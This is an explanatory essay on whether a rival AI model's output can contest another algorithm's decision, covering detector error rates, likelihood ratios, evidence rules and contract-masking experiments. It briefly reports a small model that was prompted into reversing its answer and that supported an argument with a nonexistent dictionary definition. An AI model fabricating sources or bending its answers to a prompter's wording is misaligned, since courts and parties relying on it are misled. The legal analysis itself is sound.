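# Using one AI system's output to contest another's decision in adversarial proceedings

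## What it means to answer one algorithm with another

Universities, crime laboratories, lenders and government agencies base some decisions about individuals on the output of algorithms. Someone who disputes such a decision can give her own account, call witnesses or ask for the records. She can also run a different algorithm on the same material and present its output to whoever hears the dispute. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what that second output is worth as evidence.

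Suppose a university runs a student's essay through a program that estimates whether a language model wrote it, and the program flags the essay. The student runs the same file through a second program, which does not flag it, and takes the printout to her disciplinary hearing.

The university's program is the *contested system*, the algorithm whose output supports the decision under challenge. Hers is a *rival model*, a different algorithm whose output a party offers against the contested system's. The hearing is an *adversarial proceeding* if opposing parties present evidence and argument to a decider who did not gather it, as they do before a judge or jury in common-law countries. (Many university panels do some of their own investigating, so they fit only in part.) The usual case for this arrangement, as Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) describe it, assumes that laying out the competing positions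 is the best way to test factual evidence. Lawyers developed that assumption around human witnesses, whom the other side can question about how they know what they claim. Much of the difficulty arises because nobody can question a printout in that way.

### Three jobs for one printout

The student could be using her printout for any of three purposes, and what she has to prove depends on which.

The student's most ambitious option is to replace the first program's answer with the second's, offering the second's output as proof that a human wrote the essay. The panel would then be relying on the second program to be right, so she needs proof that it is good at the task. She has to show how often it misses machine-written essays and how often it flags human ones. The first figure matters because a program that hardly ever flags anything will clear nearly everybody, including students who cheated.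 She also has to show that both figures hold for essays of this length and subject, and for writers like her, if English is her second language.

She may make the weaker claim that at least one of the two programs must be wrong because they disagree, so the panel can't safely rest a finding on the first. She then has to show that the disagreement is a sign of trouble in the university's program, though not that the rival program is right about her essay. This is harder than it looks. A program that flagged essays by coin toss would disagree with the university's program about half the time, however good the university's program was. Disagreement is evidence of error only if it is more common when the university's program is wrong than when it is right. The panel will also want to know that both programs were testing the same text for the same thing. If one flags an essay at a score of 50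 and the other only at 90, they may score the essay similarly and differ only in their cutoffs. She also ought to disclose how many programs she tried, because a student who ran ten and presented the one that cleared her has shown very little.

The remaining use of the rival model is to find faults that a person can check. Suppose the second program is a general-purpose language model, and it identifies most of the passages the university's program highlighted as quotations from the assigned book. A panel member can check the book, and if the quotations are there, the model's error rate no longer matters. The student still has to show that the quotations affected the result, perhaps by asking the university to rerun its program without them. Success also gains her less, because the university may withdraw the flag without settling who wrote the rest of the essay.

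The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that this right must amount to more than "a generic opposition to the outcome of the automatic processing". For Sarra, contesting means stating publicly what exactly is in dispute, so that a procedure can lead to a judgment on it. A list of checkable faults easily meets that description, but a bare "not flagged" from a second detector barely does, because it registers opposition without giving grounds. Sarra's argument concerns what a legal right should contain, though, and a contrary result without reasons can still be informative about the facts.

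### Witnesses, weight and the burden of proof

A lay witness tells the court what she saw, heard or did. An expert witness may also give opinions, because she has specialized knowledge that the judge or jury lacks. A program is neither, so in practice a person presents its output, and the court asks what that person can vouch for. The student who pasted her essay into a website can testify as a lay witness to what appeared on her screen, but it takes an expert to testify about whether that result is correct.

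*Admissibility* is whether the decider may consider a piece of evidence at all, and *weight* is how much the evidence counts once it is admitted. *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), in the U.S. Code, governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party offering the expert must show that it is "more likely than not" that the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

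Many judges have treated doubts about an expert's method as a question of the evidence's weight, not its admissibility. The committee responsible for Rule 702 called such rulings "an incorrect application". According to Law360's *Time For Courts, Attorneys To Use Amended Evidence Rule* (2023), the judge who chaired the subcommittee on the rule traced the error to a misreading of *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's leading decision on scientific evidence. *Daubert* names cross-examination and contrary proof as ways to attack evidence that is "shaky but admissible". A rival model's output is a form of contrary proof, so the same confusion can arise when one algorithm is used to answer another. A judge can admit a weak algorithm's output and let the rival output contest it, or can keep the weak output from the jury. Most university panels and complaints departments do not apply formal rules of evidence,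 so they admit an algorithm's output and decide only how much weight to give it.

The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence leaves the decision-maker unsure. If the university must prove misconduct, disagreement between programs might create enough doubt for the student to win, but it will not be enough if she must prove her innocence. Institutions that rely on algorithms can shift this burden without announcing it. In a scheme now known as robodebt, the Australian government matched welfare records against tax returns for about four years to raise debts automatically. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts that the government had the legal burden of proving each debt, yet it sent letters pressing recipients to prove that they owed nothing. The scheme continued even after a tribunal overturned some of the debts, until a class action led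 the government to concede that it was unlawful.

### Error rates and the likelihood ratio

*Validation* means testing a method on cases with known answers, under conditions like those of the case at issue, to learn how often it is wrong. For a detector of machine-written essays, the error rates that matter are how often it flags human essays and how often it misses machine-written ones. A single "accuracy" figure can hide a high rate of either error.

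Suppose that in validation the university's program flagged 80 of every 100 machine-written essays and 4 of every 100 human-written ones. A flag is then 20 times as likely if a machine wrote the essay as if the student did. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true.

The ratio alone does not give the chance that the student cheated. For that the panel also needs the *prior odds*, the odds it would have given before seeing the flag. If one essay in five on this course is machine-written, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and the rule is to multiply:

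prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

1/4 × 20 = 5, that is, 5 to 1

Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of about 83 percent. Counting gives the same answer. Of 500 essays, 100 are machine-written and 400 are human. The program flags 80 of the machine-written essays and 16 of the human ones, a ratio of 5 to 1. On a course where only one essay in a hundred is machine-written, the same flag from the same program leaves odds of about 1 to 5, so the student is probably innocent. It is easy to misread a likelihood ratio of 20 as "20 to 1 that she did it."

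The student's printout changes the odds in the same way. If her program has the same error rates as the university's, it leaves 20 percent of machine-written essays and 96 percent of human ones unflagged. An unflagged result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20/96, or about 0.21, and lowers the odds from 5 to 1 to almost even. If she instead uses a weaker program, which flags only 10 in 100 machine-written essays and 4 in 100 human ones, an unflagged result has a ratio of 90/96 and lowers the odds only to about 4.7 to 1. The two printouts could look identical, and the panel cannot tell which one it has without validation figures.

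The multiplication also assumes that the two programs err independently, both on human essays and on machine-written ones. That may not be true of programs that learned from similar text. Some forensic software reports a likelihood ratio directly. Programs that assess whether a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample do this, and two of them have reached different answers in the same case.

### Early versions of the idea

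Proposals to check one algorithm with another appeared in several places in 2019. In April, the Australian government opened a consultation on a discussion paper introduced in Data61's *Artificial Intelligence ethics framework*. The paper proposed eight voluntary principles, including contestability, which meant that a person affected by an algorithm should have an efficient way to challenge its use or output. The government received more than 130 written submissions by the end of May and published 116. Lyons and colleagues read all 116 and analyzed the 65 that used words such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress".

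Most of those respondents pictured an algorithm's decision being reviewed the way a human's is, through internal complaints, an ombudsman, a tribunal or a court. Several insisted on a human reviewer. One wrote that everyone has a right to "a final determination made by a person", while National Australia Bank worried that a human remaking the decision would introduce bias and produce results that nobody could reproduce. Only a couple of submissions considered contesting a decision within the AI system or with another AI system, and Lyons and colleagues do not make clear which. The closest proposals they describe came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that wanted due-process mechanisms designed into AI systems, and from health organizations that wanted clinicians to be able to challenge an output within the system. Neither proposal involves an affected person using her own model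 to contest a decision. The respondents came mostly from universities and companies, so the count does not measure public opinion, but it suggests that the idea was marginal even among people who cared enough about contestability to write in.

Lyons and colleagues wondered whether respondents favored human review on its merits or only because they were used to it. They pointed to the "trusted third party algorithm" proposed in Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), which would review decisions automatically. Such an algorithm could test whether a decision followed the rules without forcing the owner to reveal how the original system works, which owners often refuse to do. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), also by Lyons, Velloso and Miller, gives as its leading example a Houston school district that used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and, in some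 cases, to end their contracts. The company behind the system treated its source code and methodology as trade secrets, and twelve teachers and their union went to court because the teachers had too little information to challenge the results.

The same paper raises the question of whether a second algorithm used to review an automated decision would simply repeat it. It also describes a division in Australian administrative law that corresponds fairly well to the ways a rival output can be used. In merits review, the reviewing body reconsiders the facts and can make a fresh decision, so it can use a substitute answer. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful, so a rival model's answer is of little use unless the model has also uncovered a fault in the process, which might help considerably.

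The law professor Niva Elkin-Koren made the fullest early proposal, which she presented at Harvard in October 2019 and published as *Contesting algorithms* (2020). It concerned the software that online platforms use to remove posts. In the version she later developed with Maayan Perel, a competing public system, built around norms supplied by courts or civil-society groups, would check every item that a platform's system marks for removal. The platform would remove the item if the public system agreed. Otherwise, the item would stay up until human review or a calculation from the two systems' scores resolved the conflict, and the operators would then update both systems with the result.

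This makes the second of the student's three uses a standing procedure, in which disagreement stops the decision even if neither system is right. But Elkin-Koren and Perel designed it for conflicts over values. A platform's filter may be built to remove whatever matches a copyrighted work, and the public system to protect parody and teaching. When they disagree, both may be working as intended, and the disagreement reveals a trade-off. The student's case is about a fact, whether she wrote the essay, so a disagreement means that at least one program has made a mistake. Elkin-Koren and Perel also put public bodies in charge of the rival system, whereas the student had to find her own.

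### Where opinions divide

One view is that a rival model's output is ordinary evidence, which the decider should hear and weigh. A stricter view would exclude either side's algorithmic output until that side has proved its method reliable. Others think that exchanging outputs is the wrong focus, and that the affected person should be able to examine the contested system itself, including its code, data and test results.

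People who hold these views part company over five questions:

- When two programs disagree about the same evidence, does that reveal an error, or only that their makers chose different assumptions?
- How much does a second model's answer add if both models tend to be wrong on the same cases?
- Can a judge who knows less than two AI systems reach better decisions by hearing them argue opposite sides?
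- How much must a challenger prove, which was at issue in the 2026 *Newby* ruling on AI-text detectors, before a reviewing body will disturb the original decision?
- Who can actually get hold of a rival model, along with the data and the expertise to run it?

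## The view that a rival model's output is ordinary evidence

Courts already hear conflicting evidence from sources that judges and jurors cannot check. Both sides in a medical negligence case may call doctors. In *Taniguchi v. Kan Pacific Saipan* (2012), the US Supreme Court compared rival dictionaries to decide whether an "interpreter" can be someone who translates documents. In trademark disputes, companies commission surveys of what consumers take a name to mean, and each side attacks the wording of the other's questions. Some lawyers would treat a model's output the same way. Each side could run a model, as long as it disclosed how, and the decider would hear each side challenge the other's output before deciding how much weight to give each.

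The legal case for this approach starts with *Daubert* (1993), in which the Supreme Court called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence." The Court was writing about evidence that a judge had already found reliable enough to admit, so the passage doesn't settle whether a rival model's output is admissible. Rule 702 now sets out that reliability check, and a proposed Rule 707 would extend it to machine output.

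A lawyer cannot cross-examine a model's output, but she can question whoever chose the model and wrote the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Anyone with access to the model can also change one sentence of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. An eyewitness cannot be tested this way, because he cannot see the accident again with a different traffic light.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), the fullest defense of this view, proposes that courts weigh a model's reading of a contract as "ordinary, contestable evidence" when the contract doesn't cover the point in dispute. Judges now fill such gaps by asking what the parties would have agreed to, with help from trade custom, policy and their own common sense. That method is erratic. The paper cites an experiment that gave US federal judges the same case file and changed only the defendant's identity,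 which had no legal relevance. The change moved the rate at which the judges upheld the decision by 45 percentage points. A lawyer cannot put a case to the same judge again with one detail changed to check for this kind of problem.

### Testing models on hidden clauses

Arbel and Hoffman tested how much a contract reveals about a missing term by hiding one clause in each of three signed contracts from federal court files, a technique they call masking. For each contract, they wrote a dispute that the hidden clause would have settled. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

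In one dispute, a talent agency wanted its commission for a concert that the performer had cancelled because of an injury. In another, an injured worker accepted a $60,000 settlement the day after hiring lawyers, without consulting them, and the lawyers wanted their fee. In the third, a tea company told its bottle supplier to expect demand for about 110,000 extra bottles. The supplier made them, and the tea company refused to pay.

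The human readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Six language models also answered, 20 times each. The public chose the right outcome 55 percent of the time, the students did slightly better, and the lawyers reached 59 percent, but these differences were not statistically significant. The models averaged 88 percent, ranging from 70 to 100. Developers have since released stronger models, so current ones would probably score higher.

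A follow-up question asked for a detail of the hidden clause, such as the price or the exception. About 26 percent of the people got both questions right, compared with 54 percent of the model runs.

A model might do well here without learning anything from the contract, because it has seen thousands of similar ones. Arbel and Hoffman tested for this in several ways and repeated the exercise on 119 recent commercial contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026.

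| What the models had to work with | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three contracts with one clause hidden | 88% |
| The same three, rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |
| Only the contract's title and the dispute | 68% |
| 119 further contracts with one clause hidden | 87% |
| Those where the hidden clause followed the usual rule | 94% |
| Those where the hidden clause departed from it | 60% |

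The models clearly got something from the text, but a good deal of their success came from knowing what such contracts normally contain. Without the contract, they did just as well on the lawyers' fee and the bottles, but fell almost to chance on the concert. In a separate test, the models had to give yes-or-no answers about which side should win in disputes over 145 agreements. On the hardest of these disputes, seeing the contract raised their accuracy from 26 to 49 percent, which is still no better than a coin toss.

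The 60 percent figure for unusual clauses probably matters more to a court than the 88 percent. The rates in the table imply that fewer than one in five of the 119 clauses departed from the usual rule, though this estimate is rough because a model sorted them. The share may be much higher among disputes that reach a judge, because parties who can predict the answer tend to settle. If half of litigated clauses were unusual, accuracy at the same rates would be about 77 percent. Arbel and Hoffman point out that 60 percent still beats every human group, but those groups answered only the original three disputes, so their accuracy on the unusual clauses is unknown.

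The models also tended to be wrong on the same contracts, and all six missed the same five of the 119. If each had missed 13 percent independently, the chance of all six missing even one contract in common would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Agreement among them was still informative, since all six chose the same option on 89 contracts and were wrong on only two of those. But all five shared misses involved a clause that reversed the usual market or legal rule, such as a license that let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking. A party who had bargained for an unusual term might therefore find that her opponent's model and her own both pointed to the usual one.

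### How the contest would run

To show what a trial might look like, Arbel and Hoffman return to the bottles. Suppose the supply agreement covers quantities, prices and quality, but leaves open whether the buyer's forecast commits it to pay. The manufacturer's lawyer gives a model the contract and asks what a term on forecasts would provide. The model puts 87 percent on a binding forecast and 11 percent on a nonbinding one, with the rest on a third possibility. (These numbers are invented for the example and are not a test result.)

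The buyer's lawyer receives the details of that query and runs her own, perhaps with a different prompt or a different model. The judge can ask which prompt described the dispute more fairly, whether either was worded to favor one side, and whether the chosen model has known weaknesses with commercial contracts. The judge can also order sensitivity analyses, in which the parties vary the inputs and report whether the answer changes.

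She should be careful with the 87 percent figure. The masking experiments scored which option a model chose. They don't show that readings a model rates at 87 percent are right 87 percent of the time, and without knowing that, a judge can learn little from the figure beyond which reading the model favored.

Arbel and Hoffman propose four rules for the contest:

- The party offering an output must disclose the model, its version, the prompt, any system instructions and the settings, so that others can repeat the query.
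- That party must also describe the "harness", meaning the way it ran the model and the tools the model could use. A model with web access might find news about the dispute, and one with access to past chats might pick up what its user hopes to hear.
- Courts must punish fabricated outputs severely and visibly, including outputs that a lawyer obtained by covertly steering the model.
- The judge must decide first whether a model's output has any value as evidence for the kind of gap in question.

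Proponents of this view expect the disclosure rules to need little outside enforcement, because the opponent has the same contract and can run a competing query. A competing query would expose a prompt that works only in one precise wording. It wouldn't reveal that a lawyer tried thirty prompts and kept the best, since the rules require her to disclose only the query behind the output she offers. A court could close that gap by ordering each side to keep and disclose every run.

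The judge's other option is to appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Both parties may cross-examine this expert, who in the bottle case would run an independent query. A neutral expert answers a complaint about party experts that the American judge Learned Hand made in 1901. Jurors need experts because they lack the knowledge to decide a question, but they then have to decide which expert is right. Arbel and Hoffman recommend that a judge who wants to consult a model about the parties' contract herself either appoint an expert or tell the parties beforehand which model, prompt and settings she will use. If she does neither, she has in effect ordered an expert report that neither side can challenge.

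A neutral expert removes the suspicion that someone picked the prompt to win, but she can do much less about an error that most models share. In the bottle experiment, 84 model runs correctly concluded that the tea company had to pay, but all of them got the price wrong. Of those, 81 gave the same wrong answer, the price stated at the front of the contract. The hidden clause let the supplier bill at current prices or for materials and storage. If the manufacturer, the buyer and the court's expert had each run one of these models, all three would probably have reported the wrong price, and the judge would have taken their agreement as confirmation.

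### Choosing the model in advance

Parties to a contract could also agree on a model before a dispute arises. Contracts often specify which state's law governs and which court hears disputes. A "choice of model" clause would similarly name the model, the harness and the prompting procedure for resolving questions that the contract leaves open. Arbel and Hoffman compare it to clauses that adopt an outside technical standard or even a particular dictionary. Neither side can pick the model that favors it, because neither yet knows which answer it will need.

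Software changes faster than dictionaries, so the clause would have to deal with new versions. Arbel and Hoffman would read a bare reference to a model as including its successors, unless the parties specified the version available at signing. Parties could also name several models and follow the majority, but they would need a rule for ties, because no answer won a strict majority of the six test models on eight of the 119 contracts. Because the models make many of the same mistakes, Arbel and Hoffman warn that a panel mostly gives parties a way to repeat and contest the reading, and should not count as independent verification.

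The clause would also change negotiations, because both sides could run the draft through the chosen model before signing and see how it would fill each gap. If they then left a gap open, a court might infer that they accepted the model's answer. But one side might equally have disliked the answer and kept quiet to save the deal, and the court would have to find out which was true.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, doubt that such agreements would save much work. If small details of the procedure can change the result, the parties have to agree on all of them, and many depend on the particular dispute. They might as well negotiate the disputed term itself. The clause also assumes that both parties have some bargaining power. A student or loan applicant is unlikely to have any say in which model reviews a decision about her, and an institution that writes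 its preferred model into its standard terms makes the choice for both sides.

### Is there a right answer to test against?

Grimmelmann and colleagues have a more basic objection to using models to interpret legal texts. They argue that no experiment can show that a model interprets correctly, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". If courts had such a source, they would need neither the model nor the argument. Researchers can measure only how closely a model's answers match something else, such as dictionaries, surveys or judges' opinions.

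Their best illustration involves Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who gave the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases to Anthropic's model Claude. Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27 of them, or 73 percent. Unikowsky reported that in the other ten he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. If he prefers Claude's answers, he can't treat the Court's decisions as the standard of correctness, so the 73 percent measures Claude's agreement with the Court rather than its accuracy.

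There may be no single right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses *Snell*, an insurance case in which Judge Kevin Newsom asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Ordinary speakers may disagree about where the boundary of that word lies, but the question presupposes that there is one correct boundary.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, worry more about manipulation. Judges have long accused one another of "dictionary shopping", and these critics expect "prompt shopping" to follow. They got a small model to reverse its answer about the trampoline by adding the neutral-sounding question "If not, what would you call it?" They used only that model and one sample per prompt, but *Prompting from the bench* (2025) later tested prompt variations over a much larger set of scenarios.

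Waldon and colleagues also doubt that disclosure is enough when the model belongs to a company that can alter or retire it. The opponent must be able to ask the same model further questions under the same conditions, and a closed model may no longer exist in that form by the time of the hearing or the appeal. In their words, it cannot be "called to the stand". They recommend models that anyone can download and run, which would solve this problem but would rule out many of the strongest ones.

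Neither group of critics wants to keep models out of litigation. Grimmelmann and colleagues object mainly to judges who consult a model in chambers, where nobody can contest the result. They accept model output that a litigant offers as evidence, because "the trial process is the verification process." They expect opposing lawyers to ask why an expert chose a particular model, or why the prompt said "plaintiff" and "defendant" instead of the parties' names. These questions are useful only if the court knows what the output is supposed to measure. Courts know that trademark surveys measure what consumers believe, but judges still discount badly designed ones and weigh the rest against other evidence.

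Waldon and colleagues would let judges ask a model for the strongest argument for each reading and then assess those arguments themselves. That resembles the student's use of a rival model to find misflagged quotations. These arguments also need checking, because when Waldon and colleagues tried this with the same small model, it supported one argument with a nonexistent dictionary definition.

### How far masking answers the objection

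Masking is a good reply to the claim that no experiment can test interpretation. The parties wrote the hidden clause, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the contract ought to mean. Arbel and Hoffman have shown that models can recover terms parties agreed on, at least when those terms are conventional.

But real gaps differ from hidden clauses. Drafters who have settled a point tend to leave traces of it elsewhere. Another section of the concert contract, for instance, stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to its commission. A point nobody thought about leaves fewer traces. If the parties deliberately left a point open because they disagreed, there is no shared intention to recover. Arbel and Hoffman exclude such cases from their claim. They also say they are unsure whether the terms people leave out are stranger than the ones they write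 down.

Outside contract law, there is usually no known correct answer to check a program's output against. Somebody wrote the student's essay, but the panel cannot find out who by uncovering a hidden clause. The closest equivalent to masking would be to validate her program on essays, and an 88 percent score on contracts is no substitute. A refused loan is even harder to test because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The test would have to rely on people who did get loans, and they may differ from the applicant in exactly the respects that led to the refusal. Where the decision involves judgment, as when a platform decides whether a video is parody, the objection of Grimmelmann and colleagues applies in full.

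The contract models also predicted missing text, and neither side's output was a decision that the other had to overturn, whereas the student has to use one program's output against another program that has already flagged her. Arbel and Hoffman did not test whether a model can find mistakes in another system's output, or whether a judge who hears two competing outputs decides better than one who hears a single output or none. Every reader and model in their experiments answered alone. They expect the contest to expose bad prompts and weak models, which is plausible, but they base this on the general reputation of adversarial trials, which they concede is open to dispute.

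## The view that reliability must be proved first

Lawyers who favor a stricter approach want whoever offers an algorithm's output to prove to the judge that the method is reliable before a jury hears the result, because they don't trust the trial itself to expose a weak model. They would hold both sides to the same test. They worry mainly that jurors can't discount a program the way they discount a nervous or boastful witness. The law professor Andrea Roth, in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, warns that algorithmic tools may look more reliable than they are, because they seem objective and reveal little about how they work. Adding a second program doesn't fix this, because if nobody knows how often either one errs, the jury has no good reason to prefer one answer over the other.

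### How judges screen expert evidence

The best-known American test for scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye was on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., and his lawyers offered testimony from a psychologist who had used a machine to measure Frye's blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the appeals court agreed because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. New York, Washington and several other states still use this test. It spares judges from evaluating the science themselves, but a new program may be accurate for years before a profession accepts it, and a profession can accept a poor method, as forensic dentists did with bite marks.

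*Daubert* replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts in 1993. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the method has been tested, peer reviewed and published, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to assess reliability to testimony from technical and other non-scientific experts.

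Rule 702 now contains the federal test. Its 2023 amendment put the "more likely than not" burden into the text and changed part (d) to require that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of the method. A judge can therefore reject a conclusion that goes further than a sound method allows.

### Applying Rule 702 to a rival model

If the student sues the university in federal court and each side offers its detector's result through an expert, the student first needs a witness who knows how developers build and test such programs. An English professor might be an expert on essays but unable to testify about the software's reliability.

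Under part (a), the testimony must help the jury decide something in dispute. A "not flagged" result helps only if human-written essays get it noticeably more often than machine-written ones. Results from the weak program described earlier, which clears nearly all essays of both kinds, would probably not meet this requirement. If the student offers her result only to show that the university's program made a mistake, her expert would have to run both programs on essays known to be human-written or machine-written. Among the essays that the university's program flags, hers should clear the human-written ones more often than the machine-written ones.

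Part (b) requires sufficient facts or data. Her expert should be able to show that the program received the whole essay, in the same version that the university tested, and that its developer trained it on writing like hers. This requirement could be harder to meet in a lending dispute, because the applicant's expert may lack the credit records that the lender used and would then be scoring the applicant on different information.

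Part (c) requires reliable principles and methods, which for a detector means validation, preferably by people who don't sell it. A small test can't rule out a substantial error rate. If her program catches all 30 machine-written essays in a trial run, it could still miss nearly 10 percent of such essays in general, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A perfect score on 300 essays would lower that limit to about 1 percent. General-purpose chatbots are also harder to validate, because a developer may replace the model before anyone has finished testing it on this task.

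For part (d), the expert would have to show that she used the settings from the validation study, that the essay resembles those in the study, and that she has reported every run. She must also limit her conclusion to what the evidence supports. With the error rates assumed earlier for the stronger program, she could testify that human essays are about five times as likely to go unflagged as machine-written ones, but not that the student wrote the essay.

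Very little of this applies if the student used the model only to find quotations that the university's program had highlighted, because she can offer the assigned book itself as evidence. She may still need an expert to explain how the quotations affected the score.

### AI evidence in two *Frye* states

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, the damages expert for the beneficiary challenging the trustee had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculations. On the stand, he could not remember what he had typed into it or say what sources it had used or how it worked. The judge himself asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

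The judge accepted that these differences were small, but thought that any variation cast doubt on using Copilot to produce evidence. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing. He had other reasons for rejecting the damages testimony, so the outcome did not depend on his doubts about Copilot.

A spread of about 0.3 percent would hardly matter in most damages claims, but a calculation like this has one right answer once the assumptions are fixed, and a spreadsheet would have shown each step. Current chatbots can run code for such sums and would probably vary less. An expert who kept no record of his prompt would still have the same problem with any of them. The judge's experiment also had a weakness, because neither side had a chance to question how he ran it.

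An expert whose testimony the judge admits can still suffer for relying on a chatbot. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case, the defendant claimed self-defense, and his lawyers wanted to show the jury a phone video of the shooting that a video editor had sharpened with an AI program. The enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, and the program had predicted the extra detail. An expert for the prosecution testified that the enhancement had changed what the images showed. The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique, which he said used "opaque methods" to show what the model "thinks" should be there.

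The defendant in *Puloka* still had the original video after the court excluded the AI-enhanced version. That makes it an easier case than one in which a rival model is the accused's only way to contest the prosecution's software.

### The history of proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an algorithm, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". That witness has to authenticate the result by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what she says it is, which is much easier than proving that the method is reliable. This gap could help the student with her printout as much as a police department.

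The committee responded by drafting a new Rule 707. In May 2025 it voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft, according to Eckert Seamans' *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), and the public comment period opened that August. The draft required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702(a) to (d) if it would be expert testimony coming from a human witness. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

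The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it might cover emails and faxes. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) shares that aim but argues that the draft would let in more unreliable testimony.

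Others disagreed about whether a problem existed yet. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, the Justice Department's representative said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already require an expert when they needed one. A federal public defender replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships, which does work that an expert would normally do.

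The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules then settled on a substantially different draft:

- It applies to "artificial intelligence", which it defines, in words taken from a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.
- It drops the exemption for simple instruments. Instead, it exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps.
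- It sets out the four requirements of Rule 702 in full and puts the burden on the party offering the output.
- That party must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court may accept other proof.
- The party must also give reasonable notice, so that the opponent has a fair chance to respond.

The definition may create a new argument over DNA software. A program that computes a likelihood ratio from a fixed statistical model is plainly a machine, but whether it makes a prediction, recommendation or decision is less clear.

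The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge should usually consider, including the system's training data and validation, whether it keeps records that let others reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. An individual's rival model might do better than the institution's program on the last two if anyone can download her model and the institution's vendor restricts testing.

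The committee did not send this draft out for comment. It decided to discuss the draft with technologists and litigators at its autumn meeting, together with a possible rule on deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images presented as genuine. PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date* lists that meeting for October 15, 2026, in Boston. On the same day, according to Epoch Times' *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026), OpenAI told the judiciary that even future advances might not produce a scientific way to identify AI-made material. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also covers the warning. It matters for rival models too, because a party who runs a detector on the other side's video is offering a rival model and would have great difficulty proving that its method is reliable.

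Rule 707 is not in force, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. The Advisory Committee agreed in May that the new draft would need another round of public comment. That requires approval from the judiciary's Standing Committee, which next meets on January 5, 2027. The Advisory Committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said in May that a deepfake rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, a Rule 707 published in summer 2027 could take effect no earlier than December 2029.

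### Should AI output ever come in without an expert?

This was the most important dispute in the comments, and the committee considered three versions of the rule in response. The first would have required an expert to persuade the judge that the output is reliable. The second would also have required an expert to testify at trial, where the opponent could cross-examine her. The committee preferred the third, which includes the word "ordinarily".

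Supporters of a strict requirement point out that an output can satisfy the judge and then reach the jury with no witness to question. Before the October meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents the corporate defense bar, asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether a party can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The draft note concedes the concern and suggests that the opponent could respond with reports, data, her own expert or proof that the system has produced contradictory outputs. It also suggests that the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

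Opponents of a strict requirement think good test results can replace an expert. If independent researchers have tested a program on thousands of known cases and found few errors, an expert may add little except expense. Some commenters expected AI systems to become "self-validating" in time, so that a rule requiring an expert would soon be out of date. Self-validation seems unlikely to work in a dispute between two programs, since each side could produce a program that validates itself.

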